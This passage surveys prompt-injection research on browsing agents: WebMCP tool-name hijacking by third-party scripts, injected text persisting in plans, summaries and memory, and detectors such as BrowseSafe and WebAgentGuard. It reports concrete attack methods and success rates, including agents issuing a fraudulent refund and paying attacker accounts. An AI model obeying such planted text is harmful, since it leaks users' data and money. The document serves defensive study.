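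An agent could avoid most of this by keeping the tools of the two sites the task needs and removing the rest. But if a model chooses those sites after reading the pages, planted text can influence the choice.

Removing a tool does not remove what it has already returned from the agent's context. The discount tool's answer stays there, just as the Reddit comment did in the Comet attack. In a cross-page test reported in the paper on WebMCP-Phalanx, a defence, most attacks of this kind still succeeded after the tool was gone.

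### Tools that change while the agent is working

A page's tools can also become dangerous while the agent is still using the page. In June 2026 Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, studied what happens when a third-party script, such as an advertising script, adds or replaces tools during a session. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who attacked site isolation.)

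The experiments tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, paying for a shopping basket with a coupon, and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker. A task could count as completed even if the agent also leaked data.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Task completion |
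|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a malicious tool under the real tool's name before the site does | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Remove the real tool and register a malicious one under its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Combine a taken or replaced name with a misleading description | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |
| Add a tool whose description presents it as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
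| Hide the instruction in a description of about 1,200 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |

The attack with a 100% success rate exploits WebMCP's rule that a second tool with the same name is rejected. The rule stops a script from simply overwriting a site's checkout tool, but if the attacker's script runs first, the browser rejects the site's own tool instead. The agent then sees one checkout tool with a sensible name. Better models are unlikely to fix this, because even a perfectly cautious one would have little reason to refuse the tool. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much older, also failed every time.

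The attack that succeeded 94% of the time exploits tool removal. A site removes its tool by triggering an AbortSignal, and any script that can access the object controlling the signal can also remove the tool. The attacker can then use the same name for its own tool.

Replacing a tool usually broke the user's task, but Lee, Chang and colleagues note that this resulted from how they built the malicious tools. A more careful attacker could return the answer the agent expected and let it continue. As tested, the misleading descriptions are more worrying because the agent still finished more than 80% of the tasks. A user who received the sales report on time would have no obvious sign that an extra tool had copied it.

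The very long description never misled Claude Opus 4.6 or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4.6 completed the proper steps in all 40 runs. The long text was mostly filler about compliance standards. Lee, Chang and colleagues suggest that this filler may have made Claude less likely to follow the description, while Gemini seems to have treated it as a sign of authority.

### Why early insertion works better

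The attacks with misleading descriptions worked better the earlier the script added the tool. They succeeded 82% of the time when the tool appeared before the agent had read any sensitive data, 62% when it appeared after the agent had read some but before the last steps, and 28% when it appeared immediately before the final action. The success rate for the very long description fell from 38% to 12% to zero across the same three points. An agent that has nearly finished has fewer steps left where a false requirement could fit.

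An agent could defend itself by fixing the list of tools at the start of a task and refusing any that appear later. This would block late insertions, which are the weaker ones. But a third-party script usually loads with the page, so it can often register its tool before the agent asks for the list.

The timing results for replaced tools are harder to interpret. Replacement always worked if it happened before the agent started and never worked after the agent had first fetched the tool list, even if the agent had not yet called a tool. Lee, Chang and colleagues conclude that the replacement has to come before the first call, but their figures suggest it has to come before the first fetch. In the main experiment, however, the script waited for a trigger during the task and still succeeded 94% of the time, and they don't fully reconcile the two results. Searchfox lists a browser test that checks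 that a call to a tool the agent found earlier doesn't reach a new tool registered in its place. A browser that passes this test protects an agent that fetched its list before the replacement, but not one that fetches it afterwards.

Another experiment changed one field of the malicious tool at a time. The models called the tool 93% of the time on average when only its description was misleading, and 87% of the time when it was only marked as read-only. The 87% figure probably overstates the effect of the read-only hint, because those tools were named audit_logger, which sounds like a normal part of office work, while the harmless comparison tool was named diagnostic_probe. In a broader test across all four tasks, a tool relying on the read-only hint succeeded only 6% of the time.

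Lee, Chang and colleagues also tried two simple defences. One recorded the origin of each tool and rejected a later tool with the same name from a different origin. The other limited what data the agent could pass to third-party tools. Each stopped every attack of the type it targeted. With the data limit in place, the agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but the data didn't reach the attacker, so the defence worked even when the model was fooled.

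These zeros depend on the defence knowing which script registered which tool. The researchers simulated that knowledge in a program between the agent and the page. In a real browser, an advertising script that runs in a shop's main page has the shop's origin, so the origin doesn't distinguish it from the shop's own scripts. The experiment used a polyfill, a script that imitates a browser feature, instead of Chrome's own WebMCP, so the success rates in Chrome could differ.

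### Ownership credentials and their limits

The same team published a more complete defence, *WebMCP-Phalanx*, in August (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026). It combines changes to the browser with a separate model that inspects what tools contain and return. The browser changes deal with ownership and with tools left behind when the view changes.

Under Phalanx, the browser keeps the list of tools where page scripts can't access it. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives that script a credential that other scripts can't forge. A script must present this credential to remove or replace the tool. If it doesn't, the browser refuses the request with an error.

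In tests without the defence, a third-party script removed or overwrote the site's tools in all 20 attempts. With the credentials defence in place, it never succeeded. In a related test, the site's own tool answered the agent's call in all 20 runs with the defence and in none without it. The defence works however persuasive the attacker's text is, because the browser doesn't use a model to decide who may remove a tool.

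The lifecycle monitor covers single-page applications. When developers register a tool, they declare whether it should last for the whole session or only until the next navigation. The monitor watches the browser functions that these sites use to update the address bar and history, and treats a call to them as a navigation. It then deletes every tool that was set to last only until that point. Developers no longer have to remember to remove tools after each view.

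However, the script that registers the tool also makes the declaration, so a malicious script could declare that its tool should last the whole session. Sites also use the same history functions for small changes, such as recording which filter a shopper has chosen. A monitor that treated each of those changes as a new page could delete tools the agent still needed. Lee, Chang and colleagues don't report how often this would happen on real sites.

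The credential proves that a script registered a tool, but not who wrote the script or whether the site trusts it. An advertising script that registers a malicious tool receives a valid credential. If the script takes the name "checkout" before the site does, the credential protects the attacker's tool from the site. Phalanx therefore doesn't solve the problem of who registers first, which the most successful attack in the June study exploited.

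The browser's origin label can't separate the two scripts either, because both have the origin of the page they run in. JavaScript code can check which script is currently running, but another script on the page can falsify the result. Even if the check were reliable, the browser couldn't tell which script should be allowed to offer a checkout tool. A shop loads its payment provider's script and its advertiser's script in the same way, so only the shop's site can settle which one to allow.

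Lee, Chang and colleagues propose two additions to WebMCP, neither of which they tested. The browser would keep its own record of where each script came from, and the site would publish a list of the scripts it trusts to register tools. Their work on Phalanx, like their earlier study, used a polyfill, which could only imitate the protection that a browser would provide. They expect a built-in version to be at least as strong, but a script that leaks its credential would lose control of its tools in any version.

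Sites have one way to separate third parties today, which is to put their content in a frame, a page within the page that keeps its own origin. WebMCP doesn't let a frame from another origin register tools unless the surrounding page gives permission. A frame works for a chat box or an advertisement that stays in its own rectangle, but not for a script that has to read or change the main page. W3C's working group has an open issue on protecting tools from third-party scripts in the main page, and the chair noted in the 16 April minutes (W3C, 2026) that the group agreed it was important.

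## WebMCP-Phalanx and injected text that outlasts its tool

Residual exposure is the risk that injected text still in an agent's context steers later steps after the page or tool it came from is gone. Lee, Chang and colleagues measured this risk in their August 2026 tests of WebMCP-Phalanx.

### The cross-page experiment

The agent calls a tool on page A, and the tool returns a false audit claim that urges a bank transfer. The agent then moves to page B to finish the user's task, which includes a genuine payment. Phalanx's lifecycle monitor removes page A's tool during the move, but the tool's output stays in the agent's history.

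| Condition | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 100% |
| Attack, no defence | 80% | 95% |
| Attack, tool removed | 70% | 80% |
| Attack, tool removed and trust in its past output withdrawn | 0% | 100% |

Task completion fell from 19 of 20 runs to 16 when Phalanx only removed the tool. In the four unfinished runs, the agent treated the audit claim as true and asked the user to confirm the invented transfer instead of sending the real payment. A careful user would lose only some time, but a hurried one might approve the theft. These four runs probably don't count among the 14 successful attacks, since the agent was still waiting for an answer. If so, the planted text changed what the agent did in 18 of 20 runs after Phalanx had removed the tool.

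With 20 runs per condition, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs. If removing the tool had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 72% of the time. Completion fell by three runs, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a third of the time. These results don't show whether removal helped a little or not at all, but most of the attacks still worked after it.

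The drop from 14 successes to none is much too large to be chance, but the attack's true success rate could still be well above zero. If it were 14%, the agent would resist 20 attacks in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so 14% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. That bound applies only to this attack and this task, with a model that Lee, Chang and colleagues don't name.

They credit the zero to a change in how long trust lasts. Phalanx gives each tool a trust label, which in this condition also covers the tool's output. When the browser removes the tool, the label on its past output becomes invalid, and Phalanx no longer treats that text as safe for the agent to act on, without having to work out who wrote it.

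However, this condition also turned on the rest of Phalanx, including a second model that inspects what tools return. No condition withdrew the label without also using that model, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Legitimate information also loses its label. In the kettle errand, the agent needs Shop A's price for the comparison, but that price would become untrusted as soon as the agent moved to Shop B. The task in the experiment doesn't seem to have required any legitimate information from page A, so its 100% completion rate is weak evidence that the agent could complete tasks that do.

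### The quarantine model

Phalanx divides the agent's work between a privileged model, which can call tools, and a quarantine model, which can't. The quarantine model screens suspicious text before the privileged model receives it. Planted text may get past this screening, but the quarantine model can't send money or data itself because it can't call tools.

WebMCP-Phalanx's quarantine model checks a tool's description and input schema before the privileged model sees the tool, and checks what the tool returns after a call.

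Lee, Chang and colleagues tried 80 attacks of each kind against four levels of defence.

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Removing text by rule, without reading it | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantine model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels made almost no difference by themselves. The malicious tools had valid credentials, so Phalanx labelled them trustworthy. It also assigned the labels at registration, before the tools had returned any text. Withdrawing a label can therefore help only if Phalanx then changes what the privileged model receives.

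Removing text by rule was as effective as the quarantine model against returned content. But the rule replaces the whole answer with a placeholder, so an agent that needed the answer would lose it. The rule was less effective against tool descriptions because the tool's name remained. No attack succeeded when the name had nothing to do with the task, but 70% succeeded when it sounded like an essential step. The quarantine model stopped every attack in that test, whatever the tool was called.

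In the two attacks that got past the quarantine model, the agent called the data-stealing tool because its name suited the task. The other malicious tool had not yet returned the text meant to persuade the agent, so the quarantine model had nothing to inspect. Lee, Chang and colleagues suggest holding every call until the quarantine model has checked all the tools' names and descriptions. The quarantine model did not noticeably reduce task completion, which was 56 of 80 under description attacks and 61 of 80 with no attack.

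None of the 80 attack attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate, but only for the fixed attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker got past 15 of 16 description checks.

### Why old text keeps working

Because the harness resends the history at every step, an agent that ignores an instruction at step 2 reads it again at steps 3, 4 and 5. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how the timing of an injection affects an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived with the first call's result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and zero with the fourth.

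Wen and colleagues attribute this pattern to rereading, but rereading probably isn't the whole explanation. Text that arrives with the first result can influence three later tool calls, while text that arrives with the third can influence only one. But three independent chances of 5.9% would combine to only about 17%, well short of 60.5%. The tasks with early injections may have been easier to hijack. Early text can also influence the plan that the agent follows at every later step.

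When Phalanx withdraws the label from a tool's output, it deals with that output but not with what the agent wrote after reading it. The agent may have copied the false claim into a plan, a summary or a saved memory.

### Plans

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a web agent's plan already contains a step inserted by an attacker. One of their two agents, Agent-E, has a planner that divides the user's request into smaller tasks and a second component that carries them out in the browser. The researchers first added warnings and markers that made both agents reject simple injections from web pages. They then edited the agents' stored context directly, and these attacks succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt injections.

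The planner usually rejected steps unrelated to the user's request, but it was more likely to accept steps that seemed to follow from the request. For example, the steps added to a recipe search could be to find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the closest one, and send the address to a website. These results show how readily an agent accepts steps that are already in its plan. Because the researchers put the steps there themselves, the results don't measure how often a web page can do so.

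*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex during longer tasks. In one task, an agent had to issue two refunds and note that a third customer had already received one. In the response to the first refund, the agent read a false statement that the third customer's money had never arrived. It checked the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, and they matched. Three significant steps later, it refunded the third customer again, for $3,612.59, and recorded the payment in an otherwise complete report.

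By then the agent had adopted the false statement as its own reason for paying. Withdrawing trust from the original response would not have corrected that reason where the agent had already written it down. Liu and colleagues collected 479 successful attacks of this general kind, but they searched for successes and discarded failures, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such attacks would be.

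### Summaries

Compaction replaces an agent's long history with a model-written summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), each new summary in agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI builds on the previous one. A false claim can therefore survive several rounds of compaction after the page it came from is gone from the history.

Compaction can also give the claim more authority. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every one put the summary in a user message, which other software treats as the user's own words.

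Progent, one such program, reads the user's request and writes a list of what the agent may do, including which accounts it may pay. Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request. In their test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

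When GPT-4o wrote the permissions from the summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With the newer GPT-5.5, they did so in 59% of cases. Neither model allowed the payment when it wrote the permissions from the user's own messages. In a follow-up, an agent running GPT-5.4-mini with permissions based on the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

The summarizing models were good at spotting instructions. In an earlier test with planted instructions, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 kept the attacker's account number in 220 summaries and marked it as suspicious in 219 of them. But they rarely marked an account number that appeared as ordinary data.

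Fei and colleagues proved that better reading can't fully solve this. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote it, then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>).

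The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if they are statistically identical. If an attacker writes notices exactly as landlords do, the distance is 0, and a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices will also accept 95% of forged ones. The same limit applies to a quarantine model that receives only the text.

Summaries can also go wrong without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, had small open-weight models summarize their own work on made-up office and coding tasks. In new test runs, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that did not exist, while 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, contained a false permission. One summary still presented a change as approved after a colleague had withdrawn the approval.

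Chu then restarted the agent from the same point with the false permissions replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Chu decided to combine those runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. A preplanned test of invented restrictions found no significant effect. These results suggest but do not establish that such sentences steer the agent. If they do, withdrawing trust from a tool's output would not help, because the false sentence was never in the output.

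### Saved memory

Some agents save facts and preferences for future sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with the false claim that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice too.

The researchers gave agents a series of tasks, each with a fresh context, so that only saved memories carried over between tasks. They planted text in a single tool result in the first task. With GPT-5.6 Luna and text not tuned to the memory system, the attacker achieved their goal in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used.

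The planted text also spread. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did, which creates another poisoned memory. With a system called A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned memories retrieved at least one created this way. The share rose to 63% after the researchers tuned the text. Deleting the original memory would not have removed the later ones.

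Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes how outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about the user, which they could still use after the content was gone. Warnings in the prompt did not consistently help. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems often rewrite what they store, so searching the memory for the attacker's words may not help either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

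A defence can catch a claim in a plan, summary or memory only if the claim keeps its label each time the agent rewrites it. SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues, carries labels from what the agent reads into what it writes, but Phalanx withdraws labels only from what the tool returned.

### Fifty hostile encounters

A small risk grows if an agent reads hostile text often. Suppose it has a 1% chance of obeying each hostile text, and it reads 50 of them. If the chances are independent, it resists all 50 with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 60.5%, so the chance that it obeys at least one is 39.5%.

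But the chances are not independent, because a model tends to react the same way to the same words. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tried different wordings of one known attack and found success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. A figure of 1% could mean that one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An agent that read a single randomly chosen wording 50 times would then have only a 1% chance of obeying it. If each of the 50 texts had its own randomly chosen wording, the risk would be 39.5% again. Without any assumption about how the encounters are related, the total risk could be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

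Yang and colleagues' results show how strong this dependence can be when an agent repeatedly reads the same planted text from its memory. With the Letta memory system, the attacker succeeded in 15.3% of later tasks. Runs averaged 7.6 later tasks, so if the outcomes had been independent, the attack would have succeeded at least once in about 72% of runs. It did so in only 16.7%, which suggests that the text usually either failed completely or worked in most of the later tasks.

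A low success rate per task can also mean a high rate per user. Yang and colleagues filled the memory of another system, Memora, with about 50 ordinary conversations before planting the text. The attack succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs, which is the more useful figure for someone who relies on an agent every day. If the chance of success had been independent for each task, a run of average length would have had about a 68% chance of at least one success.

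An injection's chance of success per encounter can also change over time. An attacker who sees which comments work can replace the ones that don't, and one successful injection can leave a memory that makes the next more likely to succeed.

### Deleting old output

The simplest alternative to withdrawing a label is to delete old output. The open-source agent Browser Use includes text extracted from a page only in the next step's input but keeps a record of its earlier actions and their results, according to the model instructions quoted in *AgentTell* (2026). The browser harness in *Anchor* (2026) replaces old page outlines with short summaries. Both methods save tokens and remove some of the planted text.

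An agent that deletes too much loses information it needs for its task, so designers usually have it keep some notes. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes an agent that discards old output but sends the model a list of important facts, about 1,080 tokens long, at every step. This keeps the input at a steady size during a long task. But if a false claim gets onto the list, the model will keep receiving it after the page it came from has been discarded.

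Deletion also doesn't help if the agent rereads the source. In some of the tests by Fei and colleagues, the summary left out the attacker's account number, but the permissions derived from the summary still allowed payment to anyone. The agent paid the attacker in 26 of 80 such runs, each time after finding the account number by rereading the poisoned record.

### A fresh context for each site

A stricter approach gives each website its own context. In the kettle errand, one context would contain Shop A's page, another Shop B's and a third the user's webmail. The hostile review at Shop A would then never share a context with the user's emails. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of separation and reports that none of the agents it examined deliberately separated contexts.

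The prices still have to get from the shops to the email. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) proposes separate contexts for the apps connected to ChatGPT, with a mediator that checks what each app sends back to the main conversation. The mediator relies on a language model, so it can make mistakes too. Separate contexts also don't stop attacks within one site, such as a hostile email in the user's webmail.

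### Passing on only structured values

AgentSys reduces the text that passes between contexts. The main agent specifies what information it needs before the tool returns its output. For Shop A, it might specify a shop name and a price. A temporary worker agent reads the page, fills in the two fields and passes them back. The page never enters the main agent's context, and the worker's context is discarded when it finishes.

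Wen and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Isolation alone reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.2%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, down from 63.5% to 56.1%. They then added a model that checks the workers' riskier tool calls and another that removes suspicious text before a worker tries again. Attack success fell to 0.8%, and task completion without an attack rose to 64.4%.

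The result depends on how strict the fields are. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) points out that planted instructions usually don't fit the format of the data an agent needs. A field that accepts only a number can't hold a sentence, but a field for a shop's name can. AgentSys checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard data format, not that it has the types the main agent asked for. A worker could therefore put a sentence in the price field and the main agent would accept it.

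Some values don't have to pass through the worker. *SPILLWAY* (2026) notes that email and payment tools keep senders and recipients in separate fields, while attackers usually write in free text such as a message body. Ordinary software can read the separate fields directly and check a proposed recipient against them. Web pages often mix these values with free text, so a browsing agent will have fewer separate fields to rely on.

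A correctly formatted value can still be false. An attacker's account number looks like a landlord's, so the system also has to check where the number came from. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that does this, and reports that it stopped every attack in a test where the attacker spread a malicious goal over several steps. Spreading out the attack changes what the agent reads and when, but not where the account number came from.

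Fei and colleagues apply the same idea to summaries. Their system stores each of the user's messages word for word when it arrives, along with a code that reveals any later change. Progent receives only these messages, while the agent continues to work from the summary. In the rent test, the agent still tried to pay the attacker 34 times, and the system blocked every attempt. In a separate test of 40 attacked runs, no attack succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. The agent completed 13 tasks when the summary was in a user message and 19 when it was in a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction.

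This protects the rent only if the user has given the landlord's account number. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the user's messages don't contain the number, so the system would need some way to confirm that the notice came from the landlord.

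## BrowseSafe and other detectors that screen pages

The defences in the previous section limit what planted text can do after the agent has read it. A detector is meant to keep that text out of the agent's context, where it could steer later steps. If the detector misses an injection, the agent treats the page like any other and the planted text stays in its context.

### Where a detector sits

Perplexity published its detector, BrowseSafe, in November 2025, four months after Brave's attack on Comet. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) describes a system that marks every tool able to return outsiders' text, such as those that read web pages, emails or calendar entries. Whenever the agent calls a marked tool, the system sends the raw content of the result to the detector. It leaves out any summary written by another model, because the summary might omit the injection or reword it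 to look harmless.

The detector splits a long page into chunks and checks them in parallel. If it flags any chunk, it rejects the whole page. The chunks don't overlap, and the detector judges each one separately, so an attack that combines a sentence in the footer with code at the top of the page could look harmless in both places. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

The agent's model plans its next step while the detector runs, which hides most of the delay. By the time the detector flags a page, the page may already be in the agent's history, so stopping the next action isn't enough. BrowseSafe replaces the page in the history with a notice that explains what happened. The notice doesn't quote the attack, so the agent can't obey the attack while describing it to the user, and an attacker can't learn from the agent's reply.

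AgentSys instead removes the suspicious text and lets a worker try again, and other systems ask the user. Zhang and colleagues propose having a slower, larger reasoning model recheck pages that score close to BrowseSafe's threshold. The small detector can later train on those pages. The published accuracy figures are for the small detector alone, so they don't show how much the larger model would help.

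### A benchmark with harmless decoys

To train and test the detector, Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 web pages, about half of them with an injection. They began with 100,000 anonymized tool results from a browser agent with millions of users. They took text from real websites, wrapped it in eight styles of HTML, and added distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble attacks. Ordinary pages contain many such elements, including hidden form fields, code comments and invisible text for screen readers. If only the attacked pages had them, a detector could score well by flagging every hidden field.

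The eleven attack types include blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions and fake urgent messages from a chief executive. In one type, the attacker asks the agent to demonstrate how it would send data to an outside address. In another, the orders are in a foreign language. Some attacks are in parts of the page that users can't see. Others are in a visible paragraph, list item, table cell or footer that a language model rewrote to fit the page's subject, often with a web address that closely resembles the site's own.

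Zhang and colleagues ran more than 20 detection models on these pages and averaged their balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of attacked pages flagged and the share of clean pages passed. The average fell from 90.2% on pages without distractors to 81.2% on pages with three. The models detected explicit commands better (84.9%) than attacks written to read like ordinary site text (74.6%). Foreign-language attacks were the hardest attack type to detect, at 76.0%. The models also did better on attacks hidden in the code than on those in visible text, so hiding an injection from people may make it easier for a detector to find.

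BrowseSafe is the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained further on three quarters of the benchmark. Early versions trained without distractors memorized words common in attacks.

On the remaining pages, BrowseSafe flagged 84.1% of the attacks, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained one. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.904. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 but took 23 to 36 seconds per page and refused to classify hundreds of the 3,680 pages. GPT-5 scored about 0.85 and took about two seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one. All of these models are from 2025.

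The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports the company's figure as a 91% "detection rate". That figure matches BrowseSafe's balanced accuracy (0.912), not the share of attacks it caught. BrowseSafe missed about one attacked page in six. The published scores also imply that it flagged about 1.7% of clean pages, somewhat more than the 1% Zhang and colleagues aimed for.

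The detector was also retrained with parts of the data held back. Its F1 score was 0.935 on websites it had not seen and 0.863 on new attack types, but only 0.788 on attacks in new places on the page. An attacker who can edit a page can exploit that weakness by choosing where to put the text.

### Real injections in BrowseSafe++

A detector that scores well on invented attacks may still do poorly on real ones, so for *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection's wording, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a copy of the rewritten page without the injection. The October 2026 benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them with real injections. Because the pages in each pair are otherwise identical, a detector can't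 score well by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer.

The collection process also shows how many false alarms a detector can raise in everyday use. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added roughly 550,000 that contained suspicious phrases. They removed duplicates, had three large models each vote twice on every page, and kept the pages that received at least four of the six votes. Of the pages voted on, 58,036, or 5.3%, passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, at most about 11% of the distinct pages it flagged had a confirmed injection. The voting models may have missed some real attacks, but false alarms probably outnumbered attacks several times over.

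This method can't find attacks that both the classifier and the list of phrases missed. About 96% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are explicit commands. This may be because real attackers mostly write that way, or because the method missed other kinds of injection.

Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a text detector and a screenshot detector with only 0.8 billion parameters each. The training rewards a detector for classifying each page correctly and for scoring the attacked page above its clean copy. The text detector scores a page in overlapping windows and uses the highest score. The table gives each model's F1 score out of 100, followed by the share of clean pages it flagged.

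| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (text) | 98.3; 1.4% | 93.3; 7.4% | 93.0; 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6; 14.3% | 91.3; 15.1% | 91.6; 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3; 21.0% | 89.0; 21.2% | 89.7; 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5; 4.0% | 84.9; 3.8% | 84.4; 4.8% |

The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it had trained on similar pairs, while the larger frontier models had only a written policy to follow. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the larger models. The larger models' verdicts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Claude Sonnet 5 helped check that the clean copies were clean when the researchers built the benchmark, but it flagged 21% to 28% of them under the detection policy.

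The format of the page affects what a detector catches, even though every format contains the full injection. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format, but 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted. Checking all three would also combine their false alarms. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard's image detector scored 93.3 and flagged 6.1% of clean pages. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.4 on its best text format and 37.5 on screenshots. A detector should therefore be tested on the format the agent reads.

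BrowseSafe++ covers dozens of languages, and in 24.4% of pairs the injection is in a different language from the page, usually an English injection on a non-English page. But Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy by language, and the test pages include only 16 injections in Arabic and four in Hindi. It is still unclear whether detectors do worse on foreign-language attacks, as they did in the 2025 benchmark.

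Each real injection has a date, so the researchers could follow how attacks changed. By the end of 2025 they had seen 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal. Another 133 appeared by late September 2026. Attacks that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. With these dates, one could train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones to see how quickly it becomes outdated, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

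### Recognizing an attack and resisting it

Large models sometimes follow injections that they can recognize. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once to classify and once while doing a task for a user. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These results are a reason to use a separate detector and let ordinary software act on its output, even when the model can recognize injections itself.

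The researchers then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, and the attack success rate fell from 4.0% to 1.4%. An attacker who could revise the text up to 64 times still succeeded in 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. When there was no attack, the detector reduced the agent's task completion rate from 97.9% to 91.2% because it blocked 6.9% of the clean pages.

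In 14 cases the attack succeeded even though the detector blocked the page. In some of these, the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's task, and blocking the page did that. A seller could exploit the same weakness by posting an obvious injection in a review of a competitor's kettle, so that agents with detectors never read the page.

### WebAgentGuard reasons before it judges

*WebAgentGuard*, by a different group (Chen, Cao and colleagues, April 2026), describes a detector that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It receives the user's request, the page's text and a screenshot. While the detector runs, the agent chooses its next action, and a gateway holds that action until the verdict arrives. If the detector flags a problem, the system asks the user whether to continue, and ends the task if the user says no.

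The researchers had GPT-5 generate web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles, and inserted unrelated instructions at random places. GPT-5 also wrote the example reasoning. The researchers first trained the detector to imitate these examples, then trained it on new pages, rewarding only correct verdicts in the right format.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, caught 98.4% of attacks on pages from the same generator and 87.6% on VPI-Bench, an outside set of pop-ups, emails and messages. In live tests on imitations of Amazon, Booking and the BBC, the detector cut the success rate of attacks on the open-source agent Browser Use from between 84% and 97% to zero.

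A detector's written reasoning can also lead to the wrong verdict. In two failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the detector identified the injection early in its reasoning but later overlooked it and classified the page as clean.

Asking the user about a flagged page instead of blocking it reduces the harm from false alarms. In a simulation where the user approved a harmless page once, the agent recovered some of the tasks it had lost. But if the user mistakenly approves a hostile page, its text stays in the agent's history. The detector examines only the current page at each step, so it won't flag that text again after the agent moves on.

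### WARD and attacks on the detector

A detector is a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to give it instructions too. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a plain command to return the verdict "negative". This made attacks easier to detect, and the share that WebAgentGuard caught on VPI-Bench rose to 100%, probably because the command itself looked suspicious.

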